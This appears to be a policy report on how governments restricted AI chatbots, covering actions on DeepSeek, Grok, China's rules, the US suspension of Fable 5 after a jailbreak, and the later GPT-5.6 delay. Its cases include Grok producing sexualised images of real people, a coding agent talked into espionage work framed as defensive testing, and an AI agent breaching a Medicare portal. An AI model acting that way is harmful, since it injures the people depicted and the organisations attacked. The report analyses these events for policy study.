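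*DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) contrasts the results of persuasion in South Korea with those of prohibition in Europe, where authorities in at least twelve countries besides Italy also opened investigations. This contrast does not establish that persuasion works better, because DeepSeek behaved differently in South Korea and Italy. It appointed lawyers in Seoul within two weeks, but told the Italian regulator, the Garante, that it was not in the Italian market at all. The Garante might have had no more success with a recommendation, and the South Korean regulator might have turned to a ban if DeepSeek had ignored it.

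The best argument for the Italian order is that DeepSeek refused to accept that the GDPR applied to it. The company had no European office to inspect and no representative to receive complaints, and Italians were still using its website. A critic could answer that the Garante allowed only two days between its first question and a permanent ban, and did not identify any Italian whose data had been misused. The order looks like an assertion of power over a foreign company that was already leaving, although the Garante had used the same power against an American one.

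The Korean commission's authority was less obvious. A company under investigation has good reason to accept a recommendation, and if DeepSeek accepted the April one within ten days, Korean law would treat it as a formal order, according to Radio Free Asia. A voluntary suspension also leaves little for a court to review. The commission promised stronger enforcement against foreign operators when it announced the suspension, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) dates the end of the case to November 2025, when the case featured in the final of a government competition for good administration. Officials clearly regarded it as a success, but that does not show that they exceeded their powers. South Korea also has a law that provides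 for an emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services", as Perez notes, but the commission used its ordinary privacy law.

Neither Italy nor South Korea could withdraw DeepSeek's underlying open-weight model. An Italian firm that runs a copy on its own computers sends no data to China, which largely removes the privacy concern. Official pressure did not obviously harm DeepSeek worldwide. IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China data question* reports that DeepSeek's downloads rose 960 percent during the period of greatest regulatory pressure. That figure is global and largely reflects the popularity of a new product, so it does not show what happened to downloads in Italy or South Korea.

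### Sexualised images and Grok

In late 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in revealing clothes or sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Indonesia's communications ministry temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January and called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission also temporarily blocked it a day later.

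The Malaysian regulator said it had sent notices to X and xAI earlier that month asking for effective safeguards, and that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. Relying on reports was inadequate because a victim can report an image only after somebody has made it. Malaysia and Indonesia both acted under existing rules on online content and made Grok's return depend on better safeguards. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, on condition that X kept its promises.

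The evidence of harm was stronger here than in the other cases, and nobody had to estimate what an attacker might do later. The images were public, the people in them had not consented, and the fault was in how xAI had built its product. The blocks were still broad, because they also stopped people from using Grok to answer questions or write text, which had nothing to do with the images. Both governments could have first asked xAI to disable image editing, and Malaysia came close to doing so in its notices.

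A skeptic of the blocks could point to the laws behind them, which let both countries restrict online material on wide grounds, including indecency, and let officials make the initial decision about what qualifies. A government that blocks a chatbot over abusive images can use the same equipment to block one that insults its leaders. However, both blocks ended after the company promised changes related to the complaint.

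X announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The blocks may have contributed to that decision, but by then the company also faced investigations in Britain and California and widespread public anger.

European regulators have handled Grok differently. In 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the chatbot stayed online. Because the authority went to court first, X had a chance to answer before a judge, which OpenAI and DeepSeek did not get in Italy. On deepfakes, the Garante warned people who use tools such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, an app for making fake nude images (Garante Privacy, 2026). A warning does not restrict lawful uses, but it is unlikely to stop someone who already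 intends to humiliate a classmate.

### Permanent control in China

The Chinese state decides in advance which chatbots the public can use, so it rarely needs an emergency order to remove one. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that companies or universities use internally. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, this requirement covers the major chatbots.

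The measures also require a provider that discovers illegal content after release to stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Officials can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply.

These rules protect people by requiring respect for privacy and intellectual property and by forbidding discrimination. They also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A chatbot that explains a banned political movement can therefore fail to comply on the same grounds as one that explains how to make a weapon.

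A technical standard from 2024 makes part of the test measurable. Providers must keep one bank of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The 5 percent limit restricts overblocking, which Fable 5's users complained about. The US Commerce Department published no comparable limit in June. But the standard is useful to the public only if the questions are reasonable, and some of them test political obedience.

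China shows that published rules alone do not restrain a government. A Chinese developer can find out what officials require more easily than Anthropic could on 12 June, and can plan for it. But the state has far more authority over releases, because approval is compulsory, the grounds include political speech, and a developer is unlikely to persuade an independent court to overrule the regulator. A government could publish clear criteria for withdrawing models and still have more power over AI than public safety requires.

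### How the restrictions compare

Comparing the cases can show patterns in how officials act, but not what would have happened if they had left each chatbot running. In the table, "none known" means no ruling on the restriction is publicly known.

| | ChatGPT, Italy | DeepSeek, Italy | DeepSeek, South Korea | Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
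| Trigger | Bug that exposed user data | Company's reply to the regulator | Regulator's analysis of the app | Altered photographs of real people | Amazon's report of a jailbreak |
| Stated harm | Unlawful use of data, no age check | Unclear use of data, storage in China | Data sent abroad without consent | Sexual images without consent | Use by hostile military intelligence |
| Legal basis | GDPR, Article 58 | GDPR, Article 58 | Recommendation under privacy law | Rules on online content | Export-control law |
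| Notice | No written questions first | Questions two days before | Questions two weeks before | Warnings or notices days before | Calls the same day |
| Duration | About four weeks | Still in force in March 2026 | About ten weeks, new downloads only | 12 days in Malaysia, about three weeks in Indonesia | 18 days |
| Conditions for return | Nine published measures | None listed | Compliance with privacy law | Better safeguards | None in the first letter, promises later |
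| Court ruling on the restriction | None, though a court annulled the later fine | None known | None known | None known | None, lawsuit dropped |

Short notice was common, and the Garante cut off ChatGPT before sending written questions, so the lack of a formal hearing does not set the June order apart. The larger difference is that the Garante published what OpenAI had to do, and by when, within twelve days of its order, while the Commerce Department published no such list for Anthropic during the 18-day suspension.

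The type of harm partly explains this. A regulator can check whether a website has a privacy notice or whether a chatbot still undresses people in photographs. There is no comparable check that a model is free of dangerous jailbreaks, so officials worried about hacking have more trouble saying when the danger is over. They may also have reason to act on weaker evidence, because a successful cyberattack on a hospital does more damage than a missing notice. Even so, the Commerce Department could have published a narrower condition, such as blocking the technique in Amazon's report.

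Published reasons made the Italian orders easier to criticise. Blengino could question the president's urgency within days because the order was public, and anyone can see that the nine conditions left out the bug. Critics of the June order, by contrast, spent the first days arguing over what it contained. But publication did not lead to quick judicial review in Italy either. OpenAI won its case three years after the shutdown, on a point unrelated to whether the shutdown was justified. An independent regulator with a public file is a better safeguard than a minister's private letter, but neither gives a company or its users a judge's decision while the service is down.

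The cases are harder to sort by whether the order came before or after the harm. The Grok blocks followed visible harm, and the Korean suspension followed confirmed data transfers. Italy acted against ChatGPT after a leak, but mainly because of other faults. Its DeepSeek order was mostly preventive, since the Garante cited the storage of data in China and not any misuse of it. That order resembles the American one more than the others do, because in both cases officials acted within days, feared what a rival state might do, and did not say how the restriction could be lifted. The main difference is that the Garante listed its reasons and explained how to appeal.

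Every restriction outside the United States also applied to a foreign company, so the governments risked annoying users at home but risked little damage to a domestic AI industry. The US government restricted one of its own country's leading developers, which is hard to explain as protection for American business in general.

There appears to be no public case of another government withdrawing a released frontier model between July and early December 2026, though private requests like those US officials made to Anthropic in the spring may have gone unreported. Australia had an obvious reason to act after an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age, the breach took place in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. The publication reported in November that ministers were planning a crackdown on AI.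 A power to withdraw a model after it causes harm would not have helped the government before September, because it did not know about the breach.

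## Measured effects of cutting off access

Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT gave economists an unusual chance to measure the effects of a shutdown, because only one country lost access. They could compare Italian programmers and companies with similar ones elsewhere, before and after OpenAI blocked the chatbot in Italy on 31 March. Their results concern an older and much weaker model than Fable 5, so they are limited evidence about the events of June 2026.

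### Programmers' output in Italy

The often-quoted 50 percent fall in Italian programmers' output comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), a paper finished while Italy's ban on ChatGPT was still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They mainly measured releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points on the first two working days after the ban, half the average of 2.4 percent. They found no significant difference over the next three working days.

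The sample included roughly 960 Italians with a listed organisation, so the estimated drop, though large in percentage terms, amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in broader measures of the same users' activity, or in releases by people who listed no organisation.

The same economists have since replaced that paper with a larger study, which reached a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared 36,358 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days on either side of the ban. It subtracted the change in the other countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything common to all four, such as the approach of Easter. Overall, Italians were about as likely to produce code as before. The clearest fall was in closing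 issues (marking reported bugs or tasks as finished). The daily chance of closing an issue fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4 percent.

Less experienced programmers seem to have done better without ChatGPT. Among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, the chance of producing something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, against an average of 23.4 percent. Project owners also accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain was largest in the first two working days and then shrank. Experienced users' total output did not change significantly, but among people working on the same projects, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that experienced Italians had fallen behind.

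They suggest that beginners lose time on wrong answers they cannot recognise, and cite research in which ChatGPT got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong. They also acknowledge that the chatbot may simply have distracted people. The finding about accepted changes needs some caution because, when they ran the same test on the week before the ban as a check, they found a significant fall of 0.7 points in that measure across all users, where there should have been no effect. The rise among beginners that they attribute to the ban was 1.2 points.

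Many Italians looked for a way round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. On a 0-to-1 index of Google searches, Italian interest in VPNs was 0.52 higher on the first working day than the pattern in other EU countries predicted, and 0.21 higher on average over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not observe VPN use itself. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entrances to an anonymous network, rose by about 9 percent. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, so a ban with no way round it would probably have had larger effects.

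A VPN would not have restored access to Fable 5 in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the model off in every country. Users had to wait or choose another model.

### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors also reacted to the Italian ban. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 from other EU countries and Britain in the same industry and of similar size and profitability. It treated information and professional services as the industries most exposed to ChatGPT. During the ban, shares in exposed Italian companies did about 9 percent worse than expected from the comparison. By the same method, small companies did 7.1 percent worse than large ones, and young companies 6.8 percent worse than old ones.

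Part of the 9 percent reflects gains outside Italy, since exposed companies in the comparison countries did 4.7 percent better than less exposed ones over the same four weeks. Without those gains, the gap between exposed and less exposed companies within Italy is about 4 percent. The calculation gives large companies more weight, so a few of them could account for much of the result. Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole.

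The exposed companies' shares had not noticeably recovered two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors were still worried about how Italy would regulate AI. If so, a short suspension can continue to do economic harm after it ends, because investors and customers learn that another one is possible. But share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may have been wrong.

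The evidence on financial analysts is more direct because it compares analysts who followed the same companies. Bertomeu and colleagues identified 177 analysts covering 112 Italian companies and used their office telephone codes to work out who was in Italy. During the ban, analysts in Italy became 10.9 percent less likely to issue a forecast, relative to those abroad. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, which usually means some traders know much more than others.

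In the peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), Bertomeu and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. The analysts' forecasts also became less accurate. This version focuses on analysts and trading, so the 9 percent figure for share prices still comes from the 2023 working paper.

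None of these figures can be extrapolated to the June 2026 suspension. Losing Fable 5 for a day could cost a business more than losing the ChatGPT of 2023, because the newer model could carry out long tasks. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and its users could go back to Opus 4.8, whereas ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy lost it. The Italian results suggest that a ban is most disruptive at the start, and that the average effect can combine gains for some users with losses for others.

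### Harmful systems that kept running

Leaving a harmful system running also has downsides. Perez found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents, and described why.

The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez took the 1,480 incidents recorded by May 2026 and used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying the rest. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then separately classified the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

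The system was interrupted in 241 incidents. Companies or other private organisations withdrew it in 76, government agencies ordered a stop in 58, and courts did so in 41. A platform or cloud provider cut it off in 34, and an automatic cutoff inside the system stopped it in 32. Agencies and courts together stopped the system in about 8 percent of all incidents.

Somebody could have stopped the system in 340 of the 972 cases where nobody did. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either the legal power or the technology was missing. The split varied with the kind of harm.

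| Kind of harm | Legal or institutional power missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

For systems that acted with little supervision, such as driverless cars, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

Much of the table's apparently strong support for giving governments more power to stop AI depends on one rule. Perez counted harmful AI-made content that spreads on online platforms as a legal gap because victims lacked a remedy that works across borders. According to the study, platforms also can't reliably screen such content in advance, and Perez accepts that a reader who gives this more weight would move many cases to the technology column. Even where a legal power is missing, it need not be the power to suspend a whole model. For example, a duty to remove a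 deepfake within two days would help the person shown in it while leaving the chatbot available to everyone else.

The 80 percent figure depends partly on a strict definition of a stop. In 2016 a security robot knocked into a small child at a California shopping mall and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop because the harm was already over. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a stop that prevented any harm.

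Using language models to classify the incidents adds some uncertainty. Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first judgement and 0.32 for the second. Perez points out that kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here.

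Perez settled the disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personally decided those about physical harm and autonomous systems. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases where both models had agreed and changed five of them, which shows that two models can make the same mistake. The division between missing powers and missing technology has no agreement score. The 80 percent figure is more reliable, since settling the disputed cases the other way would raise it to 86 percent.

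The study counts stops but does not estimate how much harm a stop prevented or would have prevented. That amount depends partly on what the people causing the harm could have used instead.

### What attackers could use instead

On 16 July 2026, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights, after which no government could recall it. Before the weights were released, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US testing body, had examined how well the model could hack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with the most capable American models.

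| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code, in 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison, so an ordinary customer would get much less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a criminal would not need a jailbreak.

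The danger that an order against one hosted model removes depends on what the attacker wants to do. For simple flaws like those in Amazon's report, such an order probably removes almost none, since Anthropic says Kimi K3's predecessor could already find them.

A suspension order would remove some of the danger of an attack on a small, badly defended network, but a patient attacker could make up much of the difference through repeated attempts. If each attempt with Kimi K3 has a one in ten chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65 percent chance of at least one success, slightly below that of a single attempt with a model that has a 70 percent success rate. However, the one in ten rate comes from only one success in ten attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to above 40 percent.

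The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. On a real network, the first few failed attempts might alert the victim.

Repetition is much less useful for building a complete browser exploit, because Kimi K3 never produced one. Withdrawing a frontier model could therefore reduce this danger considerably, provided that attackers had a way past its safeguards. There is no public evidence that anyone obtained this ability from Fable 5. An order against one company's products would also leave attackers with other hosted models to try to jailbreak. UK AISI and CAISI note that four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack.

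GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, is a better comparison for that month's suspension than Kimi K3, which was not available then. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. It scored 24 percent on the exploit test, against 32 percent for Kimi K3, and reached step 11 of the network attack on average. So the order had more potential to reduce danger in June than it would have had in August.

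Closed models' lead over open ones is shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On the longer network attack, it matched Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI warns that open models may take longer to match the much larger improvements that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

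AISI describes this lead as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. A suspension that shuts out defenders uses up some of that time. Eighteen days is about 15 percent of a four-month lead, or 8 percent of a seven-month one. Defenders would lose less if they had another model nearly as good.

A suspension that pushes some attackers to open models can also make them harder to catch, even if their tools get worse. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The group got the agent to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing, and the agent carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign, but if the group had run an open model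 on its own machines, no developer would have been monitoring its use, and officials would have lost that source of evidence.

### Defenders, allies and Chinese developers

A suspension harms security most if attackers can switch models more easily than defenders, and they plausibly can. A criminal can try an unfamiliar Chinese model the day it appears, but a bank's security team may need permission to send it code and time to connect it to the bank's systems.

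CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the export controls handicapped defenders without deterring attackers. It notes that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the repairs every day, and that many Chinese systems have fewer guardrails than Fable 5. The size of the handicap is uncertain. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may already be finding weaknesses faster than organisations can repair them. A team with a long list of unrepaired flaws would lose little if it could not find more for 18 days, though it would lose more if it relied on the model to write the repairs.

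Critics also worry that foreign customers who want models Washington cannot switch off will turn to Chinese developers, who make many of the best open-weight models. Lawfare reports that rivals advertised their independence soon after the order. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers worldwide to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Lawfare considers the loss of trust hard to repair.

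The price difference strengthens this argument. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved. A company that tried a cheaper open model during a suspension might find it good enough and keep using it afterward.

The remaining difference in ability is the main reason to doubt that many customers would leave. In the 41 browser tasks, Kimi K3 never produced a complete exploit, which a security team may need to prove that a flaw is serious. Chinese models also carry their own political risks, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. Rivals' advertisements show what they hoped to gain from the order, but not how many customers they won. The 18-day suspension probably moved few customers by itself, but repeated suspensions would give customers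 a stronger reason to leave, especially if open models continue to catch up.

### Measuring the 18 days in June

There is much less evidence about the June suspension than about Italy. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, but they do not measure the loss. Other accounts, such as Legion LegalTech's complaint, each concern a single organisation. They show that the suspension did harm, but they are not enough to estimate how much work was lost, how many customers moved to rivals, or how many attacks the order prevented.

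The Italian method would not work for Fable 5, because a worldwide shutdown leaves no unaffected country to compare with. Mythos 5 is better suited to a comparison, because approved American organisations regained access before foreign members of Glasswing did. A researcher could compare how quickly the two groups repaired security flaws before, during and after the suspension. The comparison would be imperfect, since officials chose which organisations regained access first and may have picked those with the strongest security teams.

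The number of cyberattacks during the 18 days would be weak evidence of the suspension's effect. Attackers had many other tools, victims may discover a break-in months later, and nobody knows how many attacks would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so even a large effect on AI-assisted attacks could go unnoticed among the rest.

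Before Anthropic's launch-week records were due for deletion in July, an audit could have identified accounts that had tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and checked whether they tried it on Opus 4.8 after 12 June. If most had done so and got the same results, the order would have prevented little. If most had stopped, or Opus 4.8 had failed where Fable 5 succeeded, the government would have had evidence that the suspension slowed attackers.

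## What happened to government powers afterwards

Robert Higgs's ratchet theory predicts that officials give back only part of the authority they take in an emergency and reuse what they keep. The US government lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June 2026, so there are about five months of events to test this prediction against. Any gain in authority has to be measured against the powers officials had before the emergency, many of which President Trump had set out in an executive order ten days before the controls began.

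### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build a system for reviewing frontier models. They had to design classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed it. Officials also had to work with developers on a voluntary framework. A developer could use it to ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that would receive it early.

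The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access, so a developer that followed every step could wait well over a month before selling the model to everyone.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This wording is weaker than the ban on licensing that some news reports describe. Officials can't cite the section as authority for a licence, but they can still use another law, and a later clause preserves the powers Congress has already given each agency. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order's text. A developer could not have sued over the clause either, because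 the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

The White House had considered going further. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report from early May that the White House was weighing a formal government role in vetting all new AI models before release. Some officials preferred to give the government first access without the power to block releases, and the June order is closer to that plan.

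The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Presidents of both parties had therefore moved towards more oversight before anyone jailbroke Fable 5, so only growth in government powers beyond that trend supports the ratchet theory.

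The same briefing notes that, under a voluntary system, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. An official who cared only about safety would therefore have reason to want a stronger system.

### Anthropic's commitments

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government.

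| Commitment | What Anthropic promised | Connection with Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Early access to models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators | Partial, since it covers every area relevant to national security |
| Information about safeguards | Prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse, new safeguards to test, and threat reports before publication | Close |
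| Joint research | Dedicated teams and a significant allocation of computing power | Slight |
| A common standard | Work with officials and competitors on a voluntary standard for the industry | Indirect, since officials had no agreed way to judge the bypass |

The commitments went beyond the problem that triggered the order. Computing power for government research does not stop the technique in Amazon's report, which the new classifier already blocked in most cases. The promise of early access applies to future models, though a regulator that was unprepared for one product could reasonably ask to see the next one sooner.

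Anthropic describes the four promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so officials may not have extracted all of them. The company had been testing models with the government for nearly two years, and had spent the ten weeks before 30 June helping officials develop the approach in the executive order. It also wanted a common standard for its own reasons, and called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

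The June order changed what would happen if Anthropic stopped cooperating. Previously, Anthropic could have withdrawn from joint testing with some damage to its reputation. Now, under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's final letter, breaking its promises could bring back the licence requirement. This is a lasting gain in government power, although over only one company.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch.

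OpenAI complied the next day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a preview for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording suggests OpenAI chose the partners and then told officials who they were. Press accounts describe more government control. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that the government would approve the customers in advance, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts their number at around 20.

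The company accepted the delay as the quickest route to a general release, but wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

Officials had a technical reason to look closely at GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI and the administration considered it about as capable as Mythos 5. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests could not cover every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

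The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source said on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official disputed that account. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Yet Tom's Hardware had reported, based on unnamed sources, that Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval from government agencies. If the report is accurate, a cabinet secretary told OpenAI to obtain permission that no law required.

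The delay is easier to defend as protection than the shutdown of Fable 5. Nobody lost a tool they were already using, officials tested the model, and the restriction ended soon afterwards. Officials also treated a second company's powerful model with similar caution. However, they had acted against Anthropic because of a reported bypass, whereas published accounts of the request to OpenAI mention only general security concerns. Officials may have needed less evidence for a delay because it does less damage, but their authority now reached a model the public had never used.

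### How a request gains force

A company might obey a request it could legally refuse because refusing could lead to a more expensive order. In a hypothetical case, a two-week delay would cost a developer $40 million, while an order withdrawing its model worldwide would cost $400 million. The developer can expect to save money by accepting the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than a 10 percent chance of an order.

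Until June, no official had used export controls against an AI model, so a developer could have assumed the risk was close to zero. By 25 June, officials had used them against a company that argued with them instead of withdrawing its model, and that company's two newest models were still offline. Altman could therefore take export controls into account even if Lutnick didn't mention them.

The threat of suspension can keep influencing companies even if the government issues no more orders. A long period without orders could therefore mean that officials had given up the power, or that every company was doing what they asked.

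*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. It says the administration now sets the standards for frontier models, decides who gets them early and controls when the public can have them. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, also describes a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

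Calling the GPT-5.6 delay "licensing" may overstate it, because officials did not refuse the release and the delay lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate. Perez traces the government's influence over the company to testing agreements that began in August 2024, and OpenAI wanted a say in the new framework. But OpenAI had no published criteria to meet, whereas an applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

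Choosing who gets a new model first is itself a power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholds it from the Democratic National Committee, but it offers no evidence that anyone has tried this. A more ordinary risk is that one bank or software company gets a powerful security tool weeks before its competitors because officials trust that company more.

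### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Semafor was probably referring to the final version. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported the same day in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

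Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended briefings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model, which must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single agency is in charge.

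Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. Testing these models gives a better idea of what the public will receive. But by then the developer has usually planned its launch, so requests for changes come when delay is most expensive.

Some secrecy makes sense because if the government published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worried officials. The executive order required secrecy only for the benchmarking process. Officials could publish the definition of a covered model, the stages of a review and the rules for choosing trusted partners without disclosing any test questions.

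Smaller companies have the most reason to complain. Semafor noted that those outside the briefings could find it hard to decide whether to join a system whose rules they had not seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for the rules to be published. As the title suggests, the secrecy favours the large companies that have read them. This advantage fits George Stigler's theory of regulation, but the large companies also bear most of the burden. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

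The framework exempts open-weight models and expressly rules out any reading of its terms that would restrict them after release. This limits what officials can claim under it, but it leaves a large safety gap because open models also escape review before release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia attended the meetings, and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. The timing raises suspicion of lobbying, although officials gave up little by exempting released models, which they could not recall anyway.

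The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two critiques are one person's view. The question about foreign governments matters for safety because the British testers made progress against Fable 5's safeguards.

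### Later releases

Since then, Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, OpenAI has released the GPT-6 series, and Google has released Gemini 4. The public record does not show whether officials reviewed these models or asked for delays. Anthropic may well have submitted at least one of its models, given its promise of early access. A model that launched on its announced date could still have been reviewed, because a company can complete a review before it announces anything.

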